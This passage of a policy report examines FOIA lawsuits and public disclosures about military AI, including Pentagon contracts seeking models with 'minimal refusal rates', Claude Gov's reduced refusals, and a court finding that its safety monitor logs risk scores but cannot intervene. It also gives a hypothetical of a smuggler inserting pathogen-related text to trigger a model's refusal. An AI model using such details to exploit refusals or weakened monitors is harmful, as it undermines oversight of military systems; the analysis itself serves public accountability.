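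A published label could also contribute to escalation by mistake. Suppose a military network fails during a crisis and its owners think there is a 1% chance that a particular rival's AI caused it. If that suspicion rises in proportion to their belief that the rival does such work, a label that moves the belief from 95% to 99.7% raises the suspicion only to 1.05%. The effect could be much larger for a state that nobody suspected of such work. It could also be larger if the entry appeared during the crisis, when readers might take it as a threat, which is another reason to publish on a fixed date.

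Britain and the United States have already faced some of the diplomatic consequences of admitting to offensive cyber work. The American government has acknowledged offensive use of software flaws since 2016, and Britain's National Cyber Force openly describes disrupting other states' networks. Both governments went on to publish more, which suggests that they found the reaction tolerable. A smaller country that has never made such an admission can't assume from their experience that it would find the reaction tolerable too.

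The wording "offensive cyber assistance" could also make the reaction worse than necessary, because it leaves unclear whether a person approves each attack, and a nervous government might assume that nobody does. The National Cyber Force states publicly that its operations pass through several stages of approval, under a legal framework that involves ministers and judges. A government could add a similar sentence to its AI list if the sentence is true and auditors can check it. That would disclose a little of the configuration, but it would give a rival some reason not to treat every fault as the start of an automated attack.

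## Lawsuits over records of military AI

EFF had to sue before the government released its policy on software flaws. Reporters and campaigners have since requested records of military AI under FOIA, and in one of the earliest cases the Pentagon made something close to a mosaic claim.

### The Project Maven records

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, to analyse drone footage with machine learning. Google supplied some of the technology but decided in 2018, after its employees protested, not to renew the contract. Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, asked for records of the project's use of Google technology from January 2017 to early March 2018. The Pentagon found about 5,000 pages and withheld all of them.

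The Department of Defense first cited four exemptions. After Biddle sued in May 2023, it defended only Exemption 3 and reserved the right to raise the others later. It relied on section 130e of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which protects "critical infrastructure security information" that is sensitive but unclassified. The definition quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision in *Biddle v. Department of Defense* covers information that would reveal vulnerabilities in the department's critical infrastructure if disclosed, where exploiting those vulnerabilities would probably cause significant disruption or damage to its operations, property or facilities. The statute's examples include vulnerability assessments and details of how the military stores explosives.

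Although Exemption 3 usually requires no proof of harm, section 130e includes harm in its definition of the information it protects. It also requires the secretary of defense to determine in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for preventing it. The benefit of publication therefore counts under this statute, but the Pentagon makes that judgment. The ruling in Biddle's case did not depend on the public-interest requirement.

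The Pentagon's affidavit said that the records, "individually or in the aggregate", would show an adversary the capabilities and vulnerabilities of the department's approach to developing and using AI. In September 2024 Judge Timothy Kelly found this inadequate. He could not tell which critical infrastructure the records concerned, and he noted that an "approach" is not usually infrastructure. He added that revealing capabilities, as opposed to vulnerabilities, did not appear to support the Pentagon's case under the statute.

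The affidavit also did not explain how the records would expose a weakness, or why exploiting it would be likely to cause significant damage. Kelly observed that the connection would be obvious for a vulnerability assessment of a military base. The Pentagon had listed the types of information in the records, but in technical jargon with too little context for him to judge whether they met the definition.

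Kelly applied the same "logical" or "plausible" standard that agencies usually satisfy. The Pentagon failed to meet that standard because it had given him too few facts to assess.

He also questioned the decision to withhold all 5,000 pages. FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The Pentagon asserted in two sentences that it had reviewed every line and could release nothing meaningful. Some of the pages probably concern meeting times and travel. A mosaic claim makes separation difficult, because any harmless passage might become dangerous when combined with another. But an agency that has identified the dangerous combination should be able to say which passages belong to it.

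### How far the Maven ruling goes

Kelly was not ruling on classified information. The executive order on classification covers the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems", so the word that did not help the Pentagon under section 130e would help it under Exemption 1. The department would still have to identify or describe the damage from disclosure, but Perlin found that most judges have accepted weak descriptions.

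Suppose the Pentagon kept an unclassified list of a model's relaxed behaviours and tried to withhold it under section 130e. The entry "offensive cyber assistance" would be hard to present as a weakness in the military's own infrastructure, because it describes something the military may do to other people's networks. A list of what the model still refuses would fit the statute better, because a refusal can be a vulnerability if, for example, a smuggler could stop the model from reading a message by adding text about pathogens. The Pentagon would still have to show that the model was critical infrastructure and that exploiting the refusal would probably cause significant damage.

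It could avoid these difficulties by classifying the list. The executive order allows officials to classify previously undisclosed information even after someone has requested it under FOIA, but they must do so document by document, with a senior official personally involved or directing the work. That would take a lot of work for 5,000 pages but very little for a list of five entries.

Kelly denied both sides' motions and did not order the Pentagon to release anything. He let the department try again, provided that it raised every exemption it wanted to use, and allowed it to show him evidence in private. The government won on its second attempt in the export-restriction case of April 2026, so an inadequate first affidavit can be a temporary setback.

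Kelly gave the parties until October 15, 2024, to propose a schedule for new motions, according to the docket in *Biddle v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). Mealey's *Parties* (2025) reported in June 2025 that, in two lawsuits over AI at the Defense Department and the NSA, the parties were negotiating over the requests or production of records had begun. Biddle's case is probably one of the two. There appears to have been no later ruling on the Maven records.

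### The contracts and "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept later sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the suit yielded more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. They concern agreements worth up to $200 million each that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI made with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, and later amendments to them.

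The visible text already contains something like a list of categories, since all four contracts mention refining models for work in "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". But it lists only areas of work, not which refusals the companies would relax. The contracts also provide for officials to brief the companies on military missions and threats, and an amendment dated February 27, 2026, lets OpenAI engineers work alongside combatant commands.

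The most disputed passage is in another version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that this version requires OpenAI to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defines these models as "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates", but doesn't specify which requests they should stop refusing.

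The February 27 amendment, which extended OpenAI's work to classified networks, has the same heading. The government blacked out all the text beneath it.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in their agreement. The evidence about P00003 came out in this order:

1. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts and had told the Pentagon to exclude drafts. None of the documents it received was marked as a draft.
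2. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.
3. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version.
4. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
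5. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was.
6. Days later, the Justice Department lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, with no definite date.

OpenAI said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, and that it had rejected the language and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The spokesman's statement is narrower than OpenAI's denial because it leaves open whether an earlier contract contained the phrase.

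The February 6 signature does not settle the dispute, because OpenAI could have signed a different text with the same number. In that case, the Pentagon's FOIA staff might have released the wrong file. Comparing the executed P00003 with the released one would be the easiest way to find out, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the executed version when asked.

### What a reader can infer from the two versions

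Anyone can try to build a small mosaic from the two versions and other public facts. DefenseScoop, a news site on military technology, had already reported that OpenAI would offer custom models to national-security organisations on a limited basis. The contracts add the name "OpenAI Mission Models" and show that the Pentagon wanted these models to refuse very little. The table lists what a careful reader could conclude.

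| Possible inference | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon wanted OpenAI models that seldom refuse | Strongly, because OpenAI itself attributes the proposed language to the Pentagon |
| OpenAI agreed to minimal refusal rates in February 2026 | Disputed: the signature and the first confirmation support it, while the retraction and both denials count against it |
| The blacked-out text of February 27 has the same definition | Weakly, because only the heading is known to match |
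| The models in use refuse almost nothing | Weakly, because a contract clause doesn't measure a model's behaviour |
| The models help with a particular kind of targeting or cyber work | Hardly at all, because the definition names no tasks |
| The models help against a particular country or network | Not at all |

The repeated heading shows that the parties still planned to test and refine mission models when they extended the work to classified networks, but not whether they kept, softened or dropped the earlier definition. A negotiator could easily have struck out "minimal refusal rates" and left the heading unchanged.

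It's tempting to treat the redaction as a confession, but the government might have blacked out the section whatever it contained. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the hidden text asks for reduced refusals in some form. Officials would black out such text 95% of the time, and any other text under that heading 80% of the time. The reader's belief after seeing the redaction should be

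(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.57 / 0.89 ≈ 0.64

The belief rises by only four percentage points. If officials blacked out other text only 10% of the time, the same redaction would raise the belief to about 93%. A redaction therefore reveals more when officials redact less. This is a problem for judges who insist that agencies release every harmless passage, because the remaining redactions then point more clearly to the secrets.

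The grounds for a redaction could also help a reader interpret it. The Intercept reports that the government hid descriptions of newly added deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, but gives no exemption numbers. Corporate confidentiality normally falls under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential business information. Military secrecy could mean Exemption 1, or Exemption 3 with a statute such as section 130e. If the government hid the mission-models text only to protect OpenAI's business, the redaction would not indicate that officials feared a foreign adversary.

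The February 27 amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no such section, but this doesn't show that those companies agreed to less oversight. The Intercept was still waiting for their equivalent agreements on classified networks, which may include one.

Other public facts conflict. The Pentagon's announcement valued the OpenAI agreement at $200 million, but HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists its potential value as $1,999,999. An analyst who relied on the smaller figure, which may reflect only the money committed at the start, would underestimate the project a hundredfold.

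### Why a refusal rate says so little

Readers could disagree about what the disputed definition permits even if both sides had signed it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards". She may be right, but a refusal rate depends on what users ask as well as what the model will do.

Suppose military users send a model 10,000 requests, of which 20 ask for something the contract forbids, such as spying on Americans. The public version refuses 2,000 requests because it classifies many ordinary military questions as dangerous. The table compares two possible replacements.

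| Model | Forbidden requests refused | Permitted requests refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 30 of 9,980 | 0.5% |
| B | 0 of 20 | 50 of 9,980 | 0.5% |

Model A enforces every prohibition and Model B enforces none, but both refuse far less often than the public version, and a contract officer who checked only the refusal rate could not tell them apart. A very low refusal rate is therefore compatible with OpenAI's statement that its agreement forbids certain uses. *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that OpenAI is not supplying models with their "guardrails off".

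A list of the categories of tasks that the model no longer refuses would be more useful to the public than the refusal rate, because readers could check whether it includes any tasks the company has promised to forbid. The list would not reveal how often the model refuses. The disputed clause roughly indicates how much the Pentagon wanted refusals reduced, but not for which tasks. Advocates of category disclosure would instead publish the tasks and withhold the rate.

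An adversary would also find the clause hard to use. A smuggler trying to stop a model from reading his messages might conclude from it that his trick would fail against a mission model. If OpenAI had rejected the language, he could be wrong, and he would have learned more from testing the public version of the model.

The release was useful to the public because it let journalists ask OpenAI and the Pentagon about a specific phrase, which both felt they had to deny. In the statements The Intercept quotes, officials complained that they had released the wrong document, but none described any harm from its release. They may have had reasons not to describe harm publicly, but they could have said in general terms that the release had damaged security.

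The release might also affect the dispute over the February 27 text. If the hidden passage contains the same definition, The Intercept could argue that the government has officially acknowledged it. An agency's mistake doesn't necessarily defeat that argument, since Judge Urbina ordered the release of the CIA's 1963 budget after the agency accidentally declassified it. But the released text has to match the hidden text, which only the government and OpenAI can read. A judge could compare them in private, as Judge Seeborg did with the policy on software flaws.

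### The NSA's reports and roadmaps

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wants records that may come closer to listing what an intelligence agency's AI does. In March 2024, it asked the NSA, ODNI and the Defense Department's Inspector General for studies, plans, inventories and reports on the NSA's use of AI, including assessments of the risks to privacy and civil rights. None of the three had released anything by late April, when the ACLU sued, according to its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024).

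One of the records is a roadmap for using AI in cyber operations. Congress ordered it in a 2022 defence law and required it to identify the AI systems, applications and prototypes already in use. If officials complied, they have written an inventory of part of the government's AI and could start a public list from it.

The ACLU cites public statements by officials that the NSA uses AI to identify speakers by voice, process human language and monitor American networks. Including "speaker identification" on an official list would repeat what the agency has already made public, without revealing whose voices the agency looks for, how accurate the system is or what happens to someone it misidentifies.

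Another record is a joint report that the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA completed in October 2022. According to the complaint, they found basic gaps in how the NSA tracked its AI capabilities. That matters for the seventh step of the mosaic objection, because an agency can't fully brief cleared overseers about systems it has lost track of. For the same reason, officials couldn't be sure that a public list was complete.

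When the ACLU sued, the NSA had acknowledged the request and refused to speed it up, but had not yet cited an exemption. If it withholds the records, it will probably claim Exemption 1 for classified passages and Exemption 3 for much of the rest. A 1959 law protects information about the NSA's functions and activities, and courts have treated it as an Exemption 3 statute. Unlike section 130e, that law doesn't require the agency to show that disclosure would reveal a vulnerability or cause damage, so the capabilities argument that failed to persuade Kelly could work much better for the NSA.

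ACLU (2024), last updated in May of that year, lists the case as ongoing. The case is probably the other lawsuit in Mealey's June 2025 report, so the ACLU may have received some records since that update. The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits.

### The tax agency's data cards

The most recent ruling concerns a civilian agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Tax Analysts, a publisher of tax news, asked the IRS for the "data cards" of its AI models. In machine learning, a data card is usually a short document describing the data behind a system. The IRS argued that Exemption 7(E) protected much of the information on the cards.

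That exemption covers law-enforcement techniques and guidelines whose disclosure could help people evade the law. On October 14, 2026, Judge Cooper granted the IRS's motion for judgment in part and denied it in part, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*. The partial denial doesn't necessarily mean that the IRS must publish the disputed passages.

The taxpayers who might exploit a data card can often change their behaviour more easily than an army can. Suppose a card discloses that a model flags unusually large business deductions. Most tax cheats would already expect this. But if the card also gives the threshold, such as 40% of income, a cheat can claim 39%. Category disclosure would publish the general description and withhold the threshold.

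The tax case is a poor guide to how a court would rule on records about a military model. Exemption 7(E) does not depend on classification, and the IRS was protecting tax enforcement, not a military or intelligence operation. A judge who looked closely at the IRS's reasons for withholding records might defer much more to reasons given by a general.

### The claim no court has decided

The four lawsuits differ in what the government has claimed and in how far they have got.

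| Lawsuit | Ground claimed for secrecy | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| *Biddle v. Department of Defense* | Exemption 3, through section 130e, with Exemptions 4, 5 and 6 in reserve | Affidavit inadequate, September 2024; no order to release |
| The Intercept's contract suit | Military secrecy and corporate confidentiality | More than 400 pages released, many heavily redacted; others awaited |
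| *ACLU v. NSA* | None stated when the suit began | Apparently still under negotiation or in production in June 2025 |
| *Tax Analysts v. IRS* | Exemption 7(E) | Judgment for the IRS in part, October 2026 |

No American court appears to have ruled on a mosaic claim about the classified configuration of a government AI system. Judge Kelly came closest, but he was considering unclassified records about Google's early work for Maven, and he did not address whether harmless facts in them could become dangerous when combined.

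The Intercept's suit could produce the first such ruling if the Pentagon claims Exemption 1 for the mission-models section and The Intercept challenges it. Under existing doctrine, the Pentagon would have a good chance of winning. It could argue in its declaration that the hidden text, read alongside OpenAI's public documentation, would help an adversary work out what the military's version will do. A judge might accept that as plausible without asking which other documents the adversary would need.

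The Intercept would have a better chance if it asked the Pentagon to disclose only the general kinds of task on which OpenAI agreed to reduce refusals, if the text names any, and accepted the redaction of tests, refusal rates and technical details. The Pentagon would then have to explain why those few words were dangerous, either on their own or combined with the areas of work it has already released. The judge could check that explanation against a single paragraph instead of 5,000 pages.

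## What developers and governments have already published

A judge would need to know the baseline to check that explanation, and the AI companies have made much of it public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their military work, partly to attract customers and partly to defend themselves in a dispute over what the Pentagon may do with their models. When that dispute reached court in March 2026, facts emerged that the companies had left out of their announcements.

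### Anthropic's exceptions and Claude Gov

Anthropic described its first exceptions for government customers in mid-2024, in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The policy was in effect a short list of permitted and prohibited categories. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic's other restrictions still applied, including those on weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and "malicious cyber operations".

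Claude Gov followed in June 2025. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defence documents better, and are more proficient in languages and dialects that national-security agencies need. The company suggested using them for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. It did not name the languages, the agencies or the requests the models had stopped refusing.

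"Refuse less" could mean that a model will summarise a document that a public model might decline merely because it carries a secrecy marking, or that it will help with an attack. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon, was clearer. It stated that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests that Anthropic would prohibit for civilians, including some about military operations. It also listed software projects for "offensive and defensive cyber operations" among Claude's defence applications.

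Anthropic's chief executive had made a similar disclosure less than two weeks earlier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that national-security agencies already used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. He excluded two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, an argument that resembles the mosaic theory applied to citizens instead of governments.

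A reader who compares these statements might conclude that Anthropic's rules changed. In 2024 the company still barred its government customers from malicious cyber operations, but a court later recorded that by January 2026 the policy covering the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. The company may not regard an authorised military operation as malicious, and the two policies may have covered different agencies. Even if the rules did change, a foreign analyst can date the change only to a period of about a year and a half, which is less precise than an annual list would allow.

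The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if the company judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The policy lists what Anthropic forbids everyone else to do, such as breaking into other people's systems, developing targeting software, managing a battlefield and running fake accounts, but it does not list the exceptions. An adversary can therefore see which rules could be relaxed, but not which ones a particular contract relaxes.

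*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes how Claude should think and behave, leaves a similar gap. It covers Anthropic's "mainline, general-access Claude models", and the company adds that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it. Anthropic doesn't name those models there, so readers can only guess that Claude Gov is among them. Davidson and his co-authors wanted developers to publish redacted versions of such documents for military systems, but Anthropic does not appear to have published one for Claude Gov.

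### What the lawsuit revealed

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its two exclusions. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

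Anthropic won most of its claims in August. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation, with one judge dissenting, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On November 20 the full court had still not decided whether to rehear that case, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

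To decide whether Anthropic could sabotage its own models, the district judge had to describe how the Pentagon's version of them worked. The table compares that version with the public one.

| Layer of protection | Public version | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Follows human values and refuses some requests | Custom training; refuses less |
| Automatic safeguards | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores for prompts but can't intervene |
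| Usage policy | Forbids weapons work, unauthorised hacking and surveillance | Permits foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection; forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

The judge also found that Anthropic can't see the risk scores or the Pentagon's prompts, can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and has no technical way to enforce the usage policy. The government did not dispute these facts.

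They go well beyond category disclosure because they include part of the configuration. The smuggler in the earlier example hoped that text about pathogens would stop a model from reading his messages. He could learn from the order that Claude Gov's monitor won't stop the model, but not whether the model's own training would.

The order also mentions a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to adapt the model's use to the agency's mission. The judge did not describe the prompts. Anyone who knows what the CDC does would guess that they concerned dangerous diseases. This is a mosaic inference, but it would not surprise an adversary.

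The best mosaic argument against publishing "offensive cyber assistance" was that the entry might identify an agency's secret supplier. For Anthropic and the Pentagon, the order already puts the supplier, the department and the permission in one passage. Suppose the order raised an adversary's confidence that the Pentagon uses AI for offensive cyber work from 95% to 99.5%. With the likelihoods from the first worked example, the entry would then add only about 0.04 bits of information, a sixth of what it added in that example.

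That estimate applies to the period the judge described. In March 2026 the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and later rulings left the company's position unsettled. An adversary could learn from an official list published today whether the same work had continued with another company's model.

### OpenAI's terms and the Pentagon's own rule

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified systems on February 28, the day after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic, and published several paragraphs of the contract. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also set out three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit"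 scores.

OpenAI's account of the configuration was more detailed than Anthropic's announcements. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI operates and updates its own filters, and its cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. On March 2 it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

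Some of these details could help an adversary more than a category label would. A military unit that loses its connection also loses access to a cloud-only model, which gives an adversary a reason to jam its communications. But armies already jam communications, so under the cost rule given earlier, this detail probably changes few decisions. The exclusion of the NSA exposes the kind of gap that a complete list would, but only for one supplier. By April, according to news reports cited in the Anthropic order, the NSA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

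The Pentagon's published policy is broader than either company's. In a strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memo also includes an instruction to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman quotes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reads this instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

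An adversary who believes the memo should already assume that the Pentagon wants permission for everything it considers lawful. That makes it harder to argue that permission for offensive cyber work is itself a secret. The public learns much less from the memo, because it names no kinds of work and leaves the government to decide what is lawful. Foreign influence work remains a harder case, because an agency may have permission to write messages for foreign audiences and never use it.

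Newspapers have reported on particular operations. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running inside a military system called Maven Smart System, was proposing targets in the American campaign against Iran. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in their Brennan Center for Justice report *The Business of Military AI*, note that the military reportedly used Claude in its attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The table sorts all these disclosures by the four levels set out earlier.

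| Disclosure | Existence | Permission | Configuration | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exceptions, 2024 | – | Foreign intelligence analysis | – | – |
| Claude Gov post, June 2025 | Better with key languages and cyber data | Planning, intelligence analysis, threat assessment | Refuses less with classified information | Unnamed national-security agencies |
| Hegseth's memo, January 2026 | – | Any lawful use | Models without suppliers' limits | – |
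| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | – | – | Some specialised models differ from it | – |
| Amodei's statement, February 2026 | Planning and cyber work already under way | Two uses excluded | – | – |
| Anthropic's complaint, March 2026 | Offensive and defensive cyber projects | Foreign intelligence analysis | Refuses less about military operations | – |
| OpenAI's statement, February and March 2026 | – | All lawful purposes, with three red lines | Cloud only, OpenAI's filters, cleared staff | Not the NSA |
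| Anthropic court order, August 2026 | – | Offensive cyber, some intelligence collection | A monitor that can't intervene | The Pentagon, since March 2025 |
| Anthropic's usage policy, November 2026 | – | Unnamed exceptions for governments | – | – |
| Newspaper reports, 2026 | – | – | – | Venezuela, Iran |

The invented list near the start of this report has five entries. These disclosures clearly cover two of them, intelligence analysis and offensive cyber assistance, and the newspapers have reported a third, targeting support. The CDC episode hints at a fourth, biological defence. Nothing in the table confirms the fifth, foreign influence work, which according to earlier sections is the entry most likely to surprise an adversary.

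### How officials' statements weakened the CIA's secrecy

In June 2025 an unnamed source told Nextgov/FCW that Anthropic's Claude Gov models could work in top-secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*). A foreign intelligence service would give the claim some weight, but a leak doesn't count as official acknowledgement under FOIA.

A D.C. Circuit case about drone strikes showed how much effect an official statement can have. In January 2010 the ACLU asked the CIA for records on the use of drones to kill particular people. The CIA gave a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that it had any records. It argued that either answer would reveal whether it took part in drone strikes or at least had an "intelligence interest" in them.

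Garland (2013), in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*, applied the usual rule that the earlier disclosure must match what the agency is withholding. In a Glomar case, the agency is withholding whether records exist, so the requester has to show that officials have already disclosed their existence, not their contents.

The ACLU relied on three statements:

- In May 2009 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, answered a question about drone strikes in Pakistan by calling them precise and "the only game in town" for disrupting al-Qaeda's leaders.
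- In January 2012 President Obama discussed strikes on al-Qaeda suspects in a live online forum.
- In April 2012 the president's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, acknowledged the strikes in a speech and described drawing on "the full range of our intelligence capabilities" to decide on them.

None of the three had said that the CIA possessed documents about drones, but Garland inferred that it did. The United States used drones, he reasoned, and an intelligence agency must have some interest in them. The CIA's director could hardly have assured an audience that the strikes were precise without having read anything about them. Garland concluded that the CIA's position was neither logical nor plausible, and he refused to endorse "a fiction of deniability".

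The court had in effect used mosaic reasoning against the CIA by combining separate public statements to establish a fact that none of them contained. Agencies that make mosaic arguments for secrecy have reason to notice that requesters can also combine public statements to challenge that secrecy.

The ruling sent the case back to the lower court, where the CIA would normally have to describe the records it was withholding and justify each exemption. It did not require the CIA to release any documents or say whether it flew drones itself. Garland did not rule out a more secretive reply, "no number, no list", in which an agency admits that it has records but won't count or describe them. He thought only unusual circumstances and a particularly persuasive sworn statement could justify it.

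### What an AI list would unlock

The drone case gives agencies a reason to resist disclosing categories that has little to do with foreign spies. If the White House published the entry "foreign influence work", a journalist might ask the CIA for records about AI-written messages to audiences abroad. The CIA could probably have refused to confirm or deny that it had any before the entry was published, but a judge might now find it implausible that the agency had no interest in the subject. The CIA would then have to search its files and explain what it was withholding, and those explanations could become new pieces of a mosaic.

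This is a fair point for the objector, though Exemptions 1 and 3 would still protect the records' contents. If the list covered the whole government, the entry would also show only that some agency writes such messages, and any one agency, such as the CIA, could still decline to say whether it does. Similarly, Obama and Brennan had acknowledged that the United States conducted drone strikes, but Garland did not treat this as an admission that the CIA conducted them.

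Who publishes the list also matters. One agency's disclosure doesn't bind an unrelated agency. In an earlier case, the D.C. Circuit let the CIA stay silent about something the government's personnel office had already confirmed. But an authorised statement by a parent department can bind the offices within it, and a statement by the president can bind them all. A list from the Pentagon could therefore weaken a later refusal by the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, but probably not one by the CIA.

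Obama and Brennan spoke after a lower court had ruled for the CIA, but the appeals court still considered their statements. Officials who publish a new entry while a FOIA case is pending may therefore change the outcome of that case.

Congress could reduce this drawback by providing that a published category does not count as official acknowledgement of any related record. Agencies would then have less reason to oppose the list. But journalists would find it harder to trace an alarming entry to the records behind it, and enabling them to do that is one of the main reasons for publishing categories.

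### Whether a company can speak for the government

Companies have made most of the disclosures about AI, but the case law gives requesters little support for treating those statements as official. In *EPIC v. NSA*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for records about a reported partnership between the NSA and Google. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) explains that widespread news coverage of the partnership did not amount to acknowledgement by the agency. That ruling concerned press reports rather than a company's own announcement, but the court still asked what the agency had admitted.

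The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022) complicates the matter. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner the CIA had held, wanted evidence from CIA contractors about a detention site that the European Court of Human Rights had already placed in Poland. The contractors had testified or written about much of his treatment. An appeals court thought they were "private parties" whose answers would not commit the government, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's summary, *Supreme Court Report United States v. Zubaydah, 20-827*. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying their confirmation would be "tantamount to disclosure by the CIA itself" because they had worked directly for the CIA and played a central part in the events.

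The decision concerned the state secrets privilege, not FOIA, and the government won. The government could use the same reasoning to stop an AI supplier from testifying about a secret programme. A requester might respond that if a contractor's statements are as harmful as an official's, they should count as official statements once the government has approved them. OpenAI's statement would be a good test of this argument, because in it the company quotes terms that the Pentagon agreed to and reports what the department "affirmed". Anthropic's descriptions of Claude Gov would be a weaker test, since the company only supplies the model and can't see how the Pentagon uses it.

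The Anthropic lawsuit produced better material for requesters. A requester could argue that the government acknowledged the permission for offensive cyber operations by not disputing it, though the Pentagon could answer that declining to contest a company's evidence is not the same as announcing a fact. The Pentagon would have more trouble disowning a memo by its own under secretary, Emil Michael, which the government put in the court record. Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "in our warfighting systems" during active military operations. That is an official admission of military use, but it doesn't specify the kind of task or the operation.

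Companies may also be unable to publish this information. Anthropic has a top-secret facility clearance, and OpenAI has cleared staff working with the Pentagon. People who receive clearances sign secrecy agreements, and *Marchetti* shows that courts will enforce those agreements before publication. If officials classify even the categories of permitted use, a company that publishes them risks losing its clearance and its contracts. A contract could also restrict announcements about unclassified work, but the copies The Intercept obtained are too heavily redacted to show whether these contracts do.

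A company could therefore be silent about a category for at least three reasons: the model doesn't do that work, the company isn't allowed to say that it does, or the company doesn't know. Anthropic could truthfully list what its policy permitted the Pentagon to do with Claude Gov, but not what the Pentagon actually did with it.

### What the critics want instead

Companies choose what to announce. Anthropic's June 2025 post mentioned cybersecurity only as data to interpret "for intelligence analysis", so a reader would not have guessed that offensive operations were allowed by January 2026. The policy may have changed in between, but without dated versions, the public can't tell whether the post was incomplete or became outdated.

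Rival companies also make claims about each other that outsiders can't check. OpenAI wrote that other laboratories had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record partly supports this in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's monitor couldn't block anything and its policy was only a contractual promise, though Claude Gov's training still provided some protection. Establishing this took a lawsuit, and no comparable court record exists to test Amodei's charge, made in a leaked internal memo, that OpenAI's own arrangement was "safety theater".

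Official sources fill few of these gaps. Toh and Ayoub report that the military's AI inventories are secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. They write that Congress and the public often can't find out what types of system the Pentagon is adopting or how safe they are. If they are right, the seventh step of the mosaic objection has a practical problem, because some of the overseers who are supposed to make publication unnecessary don't get the information either.

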